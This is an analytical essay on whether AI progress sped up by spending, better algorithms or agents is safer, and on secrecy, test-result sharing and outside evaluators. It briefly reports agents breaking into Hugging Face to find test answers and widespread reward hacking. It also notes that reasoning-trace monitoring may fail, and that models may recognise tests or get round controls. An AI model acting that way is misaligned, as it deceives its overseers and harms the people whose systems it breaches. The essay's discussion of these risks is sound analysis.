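This complicates the view that spending is the safe way to speed up AI, since most of the money eventually pays for more and better chips. But Christiano doesn't think all spending is net harmful. If AI companies bought all of today's GPUs, the graphics chips that do most AI calculation, they would get an immediate boost by training bigger models the following year. The next boost would require TSMC to make more chips, and the one after that would require new factories, so each would come more slowly than the last. The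 GPT-4 he imagines in 2012 is similar, because its developer pays for a great many bad computers and nobody has to invent better ones. He adds that this argument is weaker for hardware investment, or for making language models more efficient, than for agents.

All of these figures were guesses made in 2023, and by Christiano's own rule some of them should have changed since. Agents were neglected then, but developers now spend billions of dollars on training data and practice environments, so someone who improves agents today replaces less of other people's later work. The clawback from agents has probably fallen, and software has probably lost some of its advantage over hardware as a result.

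### Why spending might be the safer source

A speed-up from spending is more likely to arrive gradually than one of the same eventual size from better algorithms. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that developers can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware usually depends on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. A company that doubles its budget has to wait for chips, buildings and electricity, but one that doubles the efficiency of its methods can use the improvement in its next training run.

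Spending is also easier to see than algorithmic progress. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt data centre campus from SB Energy, a company owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). Ten gigawatts is roughly the electricity demand of ten million American homes. Nobody could build a campus that size secretly, because it needs land, permits, power lines and lenders, whereas a new training method may need only a few pages of notes. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that major governments should have insight into training runs above a certain scale. Legislators can define that scale in terms of compute, but they would struggle to write a similar rule for better algorithms.

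Neighbours and voters can put pressure on data centre construction because they can see it. Days after the November midterm elections, OpenAI promised to change how it builds its infrastructure (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake*). This shows that political pressure can affect how data centres are built, but not yet that it slows AI down, since a company that gets on better with the neighbours may well build faster.

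The visibility of large data centres also becomes less useful as algorithms improve. Suppose a government inspects every data centre with at least 100,000 chips, because it takes that many to train a dangerous model. If methods become three times as efficient every year, about 3,700 chips will be enough after three years, and the government will have many more data centres to track. Even a large data centre looks much the same from the road whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors would have to go inside.

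The last advantage is that a rival can't copy a chip. Epoch AI explains that a better method lets a developer get more ability out of the compute it already has, and this gain applies to every chip on which the method is used. Suppose a developer owns 10% of the world's AI chips. If it doubles its stock with newly made ones, the world's effective compute rises by 10%. Doubling the efficiency of its methods has the same effect if it keeps them secret, but if they leak and work equally well for everyone, the world's effective compute doubles.

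A speed-up from better algorithms is also harder to reverse than one from spending. A government can shut down a data centre or order a company to sell its chips, but it can't make thousands of researchers forget a method. This difference is smaller for as long as a laboratory can keep the method secret.

Some of the benefit of a company's spending goes to its competitors, though. TSMC sells to many customers, so a factory that one developer helps to finance can also supply the others or lower the prices they pay. Rivals can also use distillation to get part of the benefit of a large training run without paying for it.

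### Chips can change jobs

The most serious problem with spending is that chips bought for one purpose can later serve another. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) divides a laboratory's compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research, all of which draw on the same chips. In its model of the takeoff, a laboratory at full speed puts half its compute into capability research and 5% into safety. A company that buys a million chips to serve its customers could therefore use them to run AI researchers once AI can do research.

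This weakens a later slowdown as well. In the model, installed compute keeps growing whatever the laboratory does, so a laboratory that slows down or pauses reaches each later level of capability with more compute than it would otherwise have had. The extra chips could also help safety research, but at the proportions above, ten go to capability for every one that goes to safety, and somebody would have to decide to change that split.

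How much the extra chips matter depends on what would limit a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out an economic formula for inputs that can only partly substitute for each other. Under one choice of parameters, with the stock of chips fixed, even unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold, because they would still have to wait for experiments. In this formula, the limit rises in proportion to the stock of chips, so doubling the stock beforehand would raise it to about sixtyfold.

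If that is roughly right, buying chips today makes a later explosion faster, and keeping them scarce would be a safeguard. If AI researchers could instead get most of their results from thought and small experiments, the number of chips would matter less, and a clever new method would be a greater danger. People who disagree about whether spending is safer than algorithms often do so because they disagree about how much AI research depends on chips.

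Riché's *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* suggests that a speed-up from better algorithms is safer. In that model, spending more or developing better chips before takeoff leaves more software improvements for AI to find afterwards. Work on more efficient software before takeoff therefore makes the takeoff slower, and pausing that work could make it faster. Riché also came to think that a strong open-source community might help, because people who can't afford many chips work on improving algorithms instead.

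Riché also raised the growth of spending in the simulator that accompanies Davidson's 2023 report, and the peak speed rose there too. This gives some support to the direction of the effect, although both models assume that capability depends on effective compute. Both also treat software improvements as a fixed stock, which may be wrong. One discovery often suggests others, in which case an early start on algorithms leaves AI researchers with more to work on.

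### Spending buys algorithms too

In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reviewed past algorithmic advances and ran some small tests. The team reports that the largest advances couldn't simply be scaled up from small versions, and that researchers needed a lot of compute to develop and test them. Those advances can then spread to rivals, unlike the chips used to develop them.

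Some methods help large training runs more than small ones. Forethought considers this moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic progress will be ineffective without limits on compute. Even if a law forbade developers to invent new methods, they could keep buying chips and getting more out of the methods they already had.

This is a good argument for regulating compute, but it doesn't make spending a safe way to speed up progress. The same is true of much of the case for spending. Large purchases are visible, slow and subject to permits, so a government could restrain them if it wanted to, but these features protect people only when someone uses them.

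In *Sam Altman wants $7 trillion* (2024), Alexander compares AI investment to an epidemic. It sustains itself if each generation of models excites investors enough, or lowers costs enough, for the next one to be funded, and dies out if not. He estimates that each generation costs about 30 times as much as the one before, which would put a model two generations beyond GPT-4 at $75 billion and the next at $2 trillion.

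Sums like these give lenders, chipmakers, builders and governments a reason to want the next generation, and a company with debts to repay will find it harder to stop. A more efficient algorithm doesn't create such debts. This effect is plausible, but its strength is unclear. Altman and Amodei called for slower development in September while running two of the companies with the largest commitments, which suggests that some leaders will still call for slowing down despite large investments. As far as the public record shows, neither has given up any planned data centres as a result. Large projects also create opponents, as OpenAI's compact with its neighbours suggests.

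### Are some algorithms safer than others?

In 2023 Christiano argued that improving language model agents is a kind of algorithmic progress that is unusually good for safety. Agents such as AutoGPT pursue a goal by repeatedly prompting a language model for the next step. They break a large task into smaller ones that people can understand, and they pass the results along in ordinary words. Christiano thought it much safer to reach a given level of ability this way than by training a larger model whose workings nobody can read.

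One reason is that the language model picks steps that a person who understood the goal would approve of. The agent isn't trying to maximise a number, so it has no particular reason to cheat. Better agents also don't need models as capable inside them. Christiano thinks a model is more likely to develop hidden aims if developers train one very complex system as a whole than if they connect simpler parts through interfaces that people have designed. Finally, when the work comes in readable pieces, people can check it or step in halfway through.

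Riché also argues that agents that consult a model thousands of times for every task are too expensive for anyone to run many of them. In one scenario, the first AI researchers arrive in 2030 and people can immediately run 10,000 of them. In another, they arrive in 2029, through an agent design that costs 1,000 times as much to run, and people can afford only ten. The second scenario leaves a year less to prepare, but ten researchers would accelerate AI far less than 10,000 would, and people could study them before there are more.

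Christiano's prediction has fared badly. He wrote that agents looked able to reach human-level usefulness before anyone saw a serious form of reward hacking. In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test, and by August OpenAI was calling reward hacking a common problem.

Training changed with the first reasoning models in 2024. Developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. The score might depend on whether the final answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Christiano said agents could do without this sort of measurable goal. The model still writes out its steps in words, but training now favours steps that lead to a high score, including some that a supervisor would have rejected.

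He had allowed for this possibility. His claim was about agents built from understandable parts, and he excluded systems that developers optimise from end to end. For those systems he expected the "bitter lesson" to hold, which is the observation that general methods with plenty of compute tend to beat hand-designed structures. So agents built from understandable parts may still be safer, but developers mostly built end-to-end systems because those worked better.

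One reader of the essay had considered it harmful to share methods for training the underlying model, but fine to share methods for prompting, agent design and the later stages of training. Much of the trouble came from reinforcement learning, which belongs to those later stages. If someone had accelerated agents in 2023 for the sake of safety, the result would have depended on how other people trained them.

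Some of the benefit remains. Reasoning models write at length in ordinary language before they answer, so people and monitoring programs have more to read than if the models answered at once. OpenAI's plans after the July incident include monitoring this writing more closely. But the writing helps only while it reflects how the model reaches its answer, and rewarding high scores doesn't guarantee that. Riché's point about cost has held up better, since reasoning models use more compute for each answer.

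### Altman's chip plan

In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was trying to raise between $5 trillion and $7 trillion to expand chipmaking. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman aims to build trillion-dollar AI chip infrastructure* describes a partnership in which Middle Eastern investors would fund new factories, existing chipmakers such as TSMC would run them, and OpenAI would be a key customer. The higher figure was 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023 (Daniel, 2024, *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*).

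Altman confirmed that he thought the world needed more factories, energy and data centres than anyone was planning. He was less supportive of the number, which he attributed to an anonymous source at an Intel event, Fierce Electronics reports, but he still expected that "the world is going to need a lot of compute".

Only a year earlier, Altman had defended short timelines partly because they would leave less of a compute overhang. In *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely compared that argument with his chip plan. If cheap and plentiful compute is the danger, rushing to build chip factories would deliberately create it. Lovely calculated that even 1% of $7 trillion would nearly double a year's spending on chipmaking equipment, and objected that cheaper compute speeds AI up "without any necessary increase in understanding".

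In *Sam Altman wants $7 trillion*, Alexander applied the same objection to the two kinds of spending. A developer can keep progress gradual by building the best AI that current chips allow, because AI can then advance no faster than the chip supply, which normally grows quite slowly. A giant leap in supply removes that protection. He wrote that people who had trusted OpenAI because of the overhang argument were "feeling betrayed".

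Altman did not address the overhang in his public answer to his critics, which Daniel quotes. He said people could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write essays predicting failure.

A better defence is that new AI chips differ from the most worrying hardware overhang, which consists of computers that people bought for other purposes before anyone had the software for powerful AI. Developers put new AI chips to work as soon as they arrive and can see what each increase in compute does before the next one comes. Demand seems large enough to keep the chips in use. In August 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had better models than GPT-5 but couldn't offer them because "we don't have the capacity" (Fortune, 2025). Factories also take years to build, so even $7 trillion would have increased the supply of chips steeply but not all at once.

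All of this shows that the growth might have been smooth, but the critics were mainly worried that it would be fast. To judge the plan on speed, we should compare the world that built the factories with the one that didn't, at the moment when AI becomes able to do AI research. The world with the factories has many more chips. They are all in use, but their owners can move them from serving customers to research whenever they like.

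Specialised chips don't solve this problem. OpenAI has since designed a chip called Jalapeño for inference, which means running models that are already trained. Sarah Friar reports in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that it processes more per kilowatt than commercial alternatives on a public benchmark. Such a chip may be poor at training new models, but it could still be used to run thousands of copies of an AI researcher, since that is also inference.

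The two positions also conflict at a more basic level. Speeding up every input equally would only make the same takeoff happen sooner, so the 2023 argument works only if some input stays scarce after developers have used up all the slack, and holds progress back near the end. Chips were the obvious candidate. Altman could have argued that another input, such as electricity or skilled researchers, would stay scarce instead, but he didn't, and his plan covered energy too.

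Altman's defenders can also argue that the factories would have been built anyway. The chip industry was already on course for $1 trillion in yearly revenue by 2030, according to The Decoder, and the plan might only have brought some of that growth forward. Alexander thought ordinary investment would reach the same scale over decades, which he preferred because it would give people more time. Investment has grown faster than he expected. He guessed that training a model two generations beyond GPT-4 would take about 10 gigawatts, half the output of the world's largest power plant. Two and a half years later OpenAI had leased a campus of that size, although a lease doesn't mean the data centre is running. Altman never raised the $7 trillion, so nobody can tell how much difference it would have made.

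Altman now says "It's going to be a faster takeoff than I originally thought", which he calls stressful, in an interview covered by The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*. He attributes the faster takeoff to AI speeding up OpenAI's own research, not to more chips. But a large stock of chips could increase the speed most in a takeoff driven by AI systems doing the research.

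### Comparing the sources

Buying existing chips looks safer than inventing a more efficient way to train models if there is still slack to use up and the higher prices don't lead to a wave of factory building. By 2026 neither condition held very well. New factories look worse than a better algorithm on clawback but better on visibility, so which is safer depends on whether governments will limit what the chips do. The table's entries for clawback and a software explosion are judgements based on the arguments above, because no one has measured either.

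| Source of the speed-up | Clawback | Spread to rivals | Visibility | Effect on a later software explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying chips that already exist | Probably above zero, but falling as slack runs out | Low; rivals may get fewer chips | High for large purchases | Little for the world as a whole; the buyer can run more AI researchers |
| Building factories and better chips | Probably well below zero | Moderate; chipmakers sell to many customers | Very high for construction, lower for chip designs | Probably faster, with more chips for experiments and AI researchers |
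| More efficient training methods | Perhaps a little above zero | High once the method is known, especially among rivals with many chips | Very low | Unclear; less may be left to discover, but every chip does more |
| Agents that work in readable steps | Highest in 2023, probably lower now | High; a design is easy to imitate | Low until release | May begin sooner, but with fewer and costlier AI researchers |

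## Does publishing less slow AI down, and how does that differ from spending less?

Laboratories can copy better methods from each other, but they can't copy chips. One apparently easy way to slow AI down is therefore for them to stop sharing what they find. The leading Western laboratories already publish much less than they did in 2019, mainly to protect their business. How much this slows progress depends on how long the findings stay secret and who would have used them. Hiding a training method mainly keeps it from rivals, but hiding what a model can do also keeps that information from legislators and safety researchers.

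### What a laboratory can withhold

A training method is a recipe, and a rival that learns it can use it in its next training run.

Model weights are the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them can run the model, adapt it and remove its safeguards. Publishing weights gives away the result of the training compute as well as the ideas. Without the weights, a rival must pay for its own training run even if it knows the training method. Selling access to a model gives away less, though rivals can recover part of its ability through distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs.

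Test results show what a model can do, such as how long a task it can finish or whether it can break into a company's network. A rival can learn from them that something is possible, but usually not how to do it.

Safety research covers ways of testing, monitoring and controlling models. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom judged that sharing this research "seems unambiguously good" as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. That condition can be hard to meet. For example, training from human feedback, which Christiano helped develop with alignment in mind, also helped make ChatGPT a product people wanted to use.

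### From GPT-2 to 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper about GPT-2 but held back the full model, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full weights in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had trained and released their own copy.

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave many test results but no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, data or training method. It cited both competition and safety as reasons for the omissions.

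Google had more reason than most to regret publishing, because its researchers described the transformer in 2017 and other companies built their products on it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a DeepMind researcher: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Researchers also often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, DeepMind also held back research that showed Google's models performing worse than others, and research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's.

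Chinese laboratories have been more open. In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 and a paper on how it trained the model, and several competitors have published similarly. A developer that is behind has fewer valuable secrets to lose, and openness helps it attract users and recruits.

许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"), describes a study in which John Ioannidis of Stanford and his team examined the publications of all 317 AI companies that were privately owned and worth over $1 billion at some point between 1998 and 2025. More than half had never taken a leading role in a scientific paper or preprint. OpenAI received nearly 40% of the citations, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more papers that met the study's criteria. The study leaves out blog posts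 and technical reports, where AI companies now announce most of their results, so it is a better measure of their distance from academic science than of their secrecy. One researcher quoted in the article explains that drug companies can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, whereas AI companies usually gain little from disclosure. Google, for example, patented parts of the transformer but receives no payment for them.

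Companies now also withhold some models. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that at the end of September 2026 Google kept its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't share everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, like compute and training information, is commercially sensitive.

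### A six-month secret and a lasting cut

The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose compute for the largest training runs grows fourfold a year and the efficiency of methods triples, so that effective compute grows 12-fold. One laboratory then finds a method that doubles efficiency. At the usual pace of discovery, a doubling takes

$$12 \times \frac{\log 2}{\log 3} \approx 7.6 \text{ months}$$

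so the method is worth about 7.6 months of progress in methods. It is worth only 3.3 months of progress overall, because compute is growing too.

If the laboratory keeps the method to itself, its rivals do without it until they find it six months later, and then they catch up. Now suppose that the laboratory publishes the method at once but that compute grows only twofold a year from then on, for everybody. Effective compute grows sixfold a year instead of 12-fold. Measured in factors of ten, that is slower by

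$$1 - \frac{\log 6}{\log 12} \approx 28\%$$

for as long as the lower spending lasts. The table shows how long the rivals take to reach three levels of effective compute, as multiples of what they have on the day of the discovery.

| Level the rivals reach | Method published at once | Method secret for six months | Method published, but compute only doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2 months | 5 months | 3 months |
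| 100 times | 19 months | 19 months | 26 months |
| 10,000 times | 41 months | 41 months | 57 months |

Keeping the secret delays the rivals by about three months at the first level and not at all afterwards. Lower spending delays them by less than a month at first, rising to 16 months by the end. If a dangerous system needs 10,000 times today's effective compute, only the cut in spending postpones it.

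Keeping a method secret doesn't delay the laboratory that knows it. If that laboratory is also the leader, the world's most capable model arrives on the same day as it would have otherwise. Rivals' progress becomes jumpier, because the secret creates an overhang for them, and their effective compute doubles on the day they find the method.

Hiding every new method for six months delays followers a little more. They always work with methods six months out of date, which leaves their efficiency at 58% of the leader's and puts them less than three months behind overall. That delay stays the same however many years the policy lasts, whereas the delay from a cut in spending growth increases every year.

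### What the example leaves out

Lower spending would probably slow AI by more than 28%, because researchers need compute to find new methods. In the model behind *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, a cut like this one would eventually halve the growth of efficiency too, from threefold a year to about 1.7-fold. Effective compute would then grow about 3.5-fold a year, which is 50% slower than before. The full slowdown would take some time to arrive, and developers short of chips might offset part of it by putting more effort into efficiency.

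Secrecy could also turn a temporary delay into a lasting slowdown, because laboratories end up repeating each other's work. Suppose four laboratories each discover a different useful method in the same year. Publishing would give each of them all four methods, but if they keep their results secret, each may spend the next year looking for the three that the others already know. New methods often build on old ones, so repeating work also delays later discoveries. Even the leader slows down, because it can no longer read about its rivals' discoveries. The effect is largest when several laboratories of similar size all stop publishing. It is smaller today than it could be, because the leading American laboratories can still read the Chinese papers.

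Publishing less could also speed AI up by increasing investment. Bostrom draws on an economic idea that goes back to Joseph Schumpeter, that a company has less reason to pay for research if competitors can use the results for free. A rule that forced laboratories to share their methods might therefore reduce investment by making secrets worth less. People debating transparency rules for AI companies have made the same suggestion, but they don't rely on it much.

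Companies would still have several reasons to do research under such a rule. They have to do some research of their own to understand anyone else's. Copying takes time, so the inventor gets a head start. Companies also profit when a new idea raises the value of something they own. Bostrom's example is a mining company that finds a way to work deposits it couldn't reach before, and gains even if other mines copy the technique. Talented researchers also prefer employers who let them publish. Bostrom finds a general rule's effect on the speed of progress ambiguous, but thinks a single laboratory that chooses to be more open probably speeds the field up, since its rivals can still profit from their own secrets.

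For AI companies, the asset that rises in value is usually a stock of chips. Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models while spending tens of billions of dollars a year on infrastructure. That is only one company, but it suggests that compulsory sharing would not cut investment enough to be a good way to slow AI down.

### How quickly rivals find the same thing

The six months in the example are a guess, and the evidence on how long secrets last comes mostly from anecdotes.

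The most disputed case is chain-of-thought prompting. Critics of Christiano's view think the field moved more slowly because few people knew about the technique, whereas he thinks people rediscovered it within two months and then had to wait for better models. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* he adds that people inside OpenAI had discussed it before they trained GPT-3, and that few outsiders had access to the model. He describes a similar pattern with LangChain and AutoGPT, two early tools for building agents, saying that people developed them independently several times and adopted them before they really worked.

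The critics object that research isn't an efficient market. Few people work at the cutting edge, and before ChatGPT they faced little commercial pressure, so an idea that seems obvious to one researcher may not occur to the others for a long time. The evidence is mixed. In January 2022, Google researchers reported that chain-of-thought prompting helped only models with around 100 billion adjustable values or more. That fits Christiano's claim that the field was waiting for better models, except that GPT-3 already existed and was larger than this. In any case, the objection carries less weight now, because many more people are looking for improvements and much more money depends on finding them.

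Reasoning models are a more recent case. OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024, hid most of their reasoning from users and did not publish the training method. By January 2025, four months later, DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Moonshot, had both published methods that worked. OpenAI must have had its method for some time before the release, and press reports of a similar project go back to November 2023, so the secret may have lasted more than a year. Even without the method, rivals learned from the release that the approach was worth trying, which may have been the most useful thing they could have learned.

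Ideas also spread when people move between companies. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI worry that outside evaluators working inside the companies could take proprietary information to rivals. One precaution under discussion would bar evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. The companies evidently think one person could leak valuable secrets. Their own researchers know far more than outside evaluators and often change employers.

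The typical secret probably lasts longer than the ones in these examples, because we hear about a secret only after somebody has rediscovered or leaked it. A method that one laboratory has kept hidden for three years wouldn't appear among them.

### How much the secrets are worth

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, try to measure the advantage that companies get from methods of their own. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice exam, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then explained each score *y*, measured as a fraction of 1, with four terms:

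$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = b \log(\text{compute}) + \text{period} + \text{company} + \text{model}$$

The period term measures progress that everyone shares, and the company term measures how much better a company's models do than their compute and release date would predict. The model term is whatever remains.

Shared progress came to a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or somewhat more than threefold a year. So methods kept spreading, or several companies kept finding the same ones, while the leading laboratories were becoming more secretive. Which company built a model accounts for 14–18% of the differences in performance, though the effect is large in some cases. Microsoft's models used their compute 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's 2.3 times as efficiently.

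These factors don't measure the value of secrets. Microsoft's models in this period were mostly small, and it trained them with text written by larger models. They looked very efficient because the calculation ignores the larger models' compute, but Microsoft had published papers on the method. A company's term is also fixed for the whole period, so if a company had a method to itself for six months, much of the benefit would show up in the model term. That term is large, as two models from the same company can differ more than 40-fold in efficiency.

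Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They find that extra compute can explain the whole improvement from the best model of their first period, one of Meta's Llama models, to the best of their last, GPT-4.5. That comparison probably overstates the role of compute. It implies that the best models' training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold in about two years, whereas Epoch AI has measured fivefold growth a year for the largest training runs. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was also considerably better than any Llama model of that year. If compute had grown fivefold a year, it would have risen about 14-fold between the two periods and would account for a little over half of the combined gain from compute and shared methods.

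The results for weaker models are more relevant to secrecy. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score on the exam fell 50-fold, with shared and private methods contributing about equally. Hiding methods may therefore do more to keep existing abilities from developers with few chips than to delay new ones. That could matter a lot for misuse, but less for takeoff speed.

### Openness and the race

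Bostrom also worries less about how openness affects speed than about how it changes the end of the race. If everyone has the same algorithms, competitors differ only in compute and data, so more of them will be close to the front when somebody builds superintelligence.

A close race makes it hard for the leader to pause. If a developer has a working system but needs six more months to design, install and test the means of controlling it, a year's lead gives it enough time, but with a two-month lead it would have to let a less careful developer go first. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards. A close race also makes it hard to adopt any safety measure that makes a system worse at its job. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a comfortable lead can use it without falling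 behind.

This is a stronger reason for secrecy than the hope of slowing the whole field. But it works only if secrecy produces a long enough lead, and in the illustration above, hiding every method for six months produced a lead of less than three months. The leader must also use that lead to work on safety, since otherwise secrecy only makes the race less even.

Openness has advantages that count against publishing less. It makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI, and OpenAI gave preventing that as one of its reasons for existing. Developers who expect to share in the benefits even if they lose the race also have less reason to cut corners on safety. Some people argue that many competing AI systems would keep each other in check, but Bostrom doubts it. Laboratories that use the same published code may build systems with the same flaw, and those systems could fail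 together.

One compromise is to publish while dangerous AI is far off and stop later. Most of what a laboratory releases early would have spread by the time dangerous AI is near anyway, so early openness does little to make the race closer. But as Bostrom points out, a policy that a laboratory can reverse is no use as a promise. OpenAI has since shown how easily a laboratory can change course. It was founded in 2015 with openness in its name, and just over seven years later it published a report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size.

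The argument about the race applies to openness about methods and code. Bostrom has mixed views on openness about capabilities, because that openness lets governments and the public prepare but might also encourage competitors.

### Sharing test results

In 2023, Christiano was encouraging ARC Evals, now called METR, to publish more about what language model agents could and couldn't do. He wanted it to share its tasks, its results, and descriptions of the agents' strengths and weaknesses, including some details of agent design that are hard to separate from the results. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he argues mostly that underestimating AI is harmful. Developers who underestimate a model won't guard its weights properly. They may also wrongly assume that it can't tell a test from real use or find a way around their controls. Legislators respond largely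 to what AI can visibly do, so if they underestimate it, they respond late.

He guesses that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk of an AI takeover by tens of percent, and that the benefits of sharing are 5 to 10 times the cost of the acceleration it causes. If sharing reduced the risk by 30%, for instance, acceleration would take back only 3 to 6 points of that. He calls the second figure a wild guess, but he gives several reasons for thinking the cost is small:

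- The people who push progress along already know roughly what the models can do, so published results mainly inform everyone else.
- Those people are also going nearly as fast as they can. More enthusiasm runs into shortages of chips, money and trained researchers.
- Clawback returns some of the lost time.
- Recent progress had come mostly from scale and general efficiency, which don't require a detailed picture of a model's abilities.

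There are good objections to this. An impressive result can attract money from people who were not paying attention to AI, as ChatGPT did. Christiano accepts that better tests could also help researchers make progress. That danger has grown since he wrote, because a well-designed public test of an agent's abilities is now close to being an environment for training agents. Detailed results can also point rivals towards the right line of research. If only the careful companies publish, the information flows from them to the reckless ones.

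The last problem is a reason to require disclosure from every company, and a laboratory could deal with the others by publishing its scores while keeping the tasks private. The argument that insiders already know seems stronger in 2026 than it was in 2023. Competitors and investors follow each other's progress closely and are racing about as hard as they can. Members of the public who hear that AI is speeding up research inside a laboratory can't easily tell whether that is true or just marketing. Credible test results would therefore change the public's beliefs much more than those of competitors and investors.

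Nobody has measured either side of Christiano's ratio. The estimate could be several times too favourable and sharing would still come out ahead, but the case for publishing training methods has no such margin. The ratio also depends on people doing something useful with what they learn, and the response to the July incident was weak. But most of that response came after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed what happened, and people would have had very little to respond to without the disclosure.

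### Gradual inside, sudden outside

Secrecy about results also deprives outsiders of the benefits of a smooth takeoff. Suppose a company's best model has been gaining 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and progress inside the company then doubles to 28 points a year. If the company stops releasing its best models for 18 months, its staff still see steady gains of two or three points a month. Everybody else sees a gain of 42 points at once when the company releases its next model, equal to three years of progress at the earlier rate.

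A steady delay is less harmful. If the company released every model exactly a year late, outsiders would still see small steps, but they would be writing rules and designing defences for last year's systems. Meanwhile the company could use the newer ones for its own research. (A waiting period is different because it delays that use too.)

Companies can have good reasons to withhold a dangerous model from the public, but they can still publish its test scores. This removes most of the surprise without giving anyone the weights or the method. Companies currently decide for themselves whether to do so. Until now, they have been under pressure to show what their models can do because they need customers, investors and recruits. But a company might prefer to stay quiet if it feared a rival's reaction, theft by a foreign government or intervention by its own. Secrecy would also get easier as AI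 took over more of the work and fewer employees had to know about a new model.

Withholding a model also shuts out safety researchers who don't work for its developer. It keeps outsiders from making the model more powerful too, but Bostrom gives two reasons why the harm to safety is greater. First, developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, which is tested constantly, so outside review is more useful for safety. Second, outsiders are more likely to work on safety, because everyone benefits from it and no single company can keep the profits.

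AI laboratories have begun giving a few outside evaluators access to information they keep from everyone else. In a pilot exercise in February and March 2026, METR studied the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies held back nothing important to its conclusions. In October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The public would get the evaluators' conclusions and some of their evidence without rivals learning how to build the models.

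A source told Reuters that what laboratories regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. For example, knowing how much compute went into a model helps both forecasters and competitors. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had promised in September that evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised something similar. But until at least 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published, according to two sources cited in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

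Anthropic disputes that this describes all its work with evaluators. It told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it usually removes confidential details without seeking to approve whole reports, and that evaluators may say when it has made large cuts. This disclosure is useful because readers who know that something important is missing can at least give the conclusions less weight.

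Employees could also tell outsiders what is happening, but some say they can't. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports growing frustration at Google DeepMind in London over contracts that restrict what staff may say publicly. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) describes the clauses as a lifetime ban on criticising the company. Google says it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts for new ones. The researchers want it to change the old contracts too.

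## Does the argument survive once AI does the research?

Clawback depends on something slow limiting AI progress later, and training new researchers has been one of those limits. Once AI can do the research, a laboratory can add researchers by running more copies of a model, which removes much of that delay. Whether hurrying can still make the takeoff slower then depends on what else limits progress and how many chips are already available at that point.

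### A loop on the same chips

A better model finds more efficient methods. With those methods, a laboratory can train an even better model on the chips it already has, or run more copies of the current one. The new model or the extra copies then look for the next improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for the end point of this process, an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. The company writes that it has not reached that point, might never reach it, and would need "enough compute" to do so. In a software intelligence explosion, which is a more extreme possibility, progress keeps accelerating even if nobody adds any chips.

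Progress doesn't necessarily accelerate once AI does the research. Each doubling of efficiency usually takes more research than the one before, because the easy improvements run out. But each doubling also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Progress accelerates if a gain in efficiency increases the amount of research being done by more than it increases the amount needed for the next gain.

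Suppose AI does all the research, the first doubling takes a year, and twice as many researchers work on the second. If the second doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the first, it takes 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months. If it needs 2.5 times as much, it takes 15 months.

| Doubling of efficiency | Each needs 1.5 times as much research as the last | Each needs 2.5 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
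| Second | 9 | 15 |
| Third | 7 | 19 |
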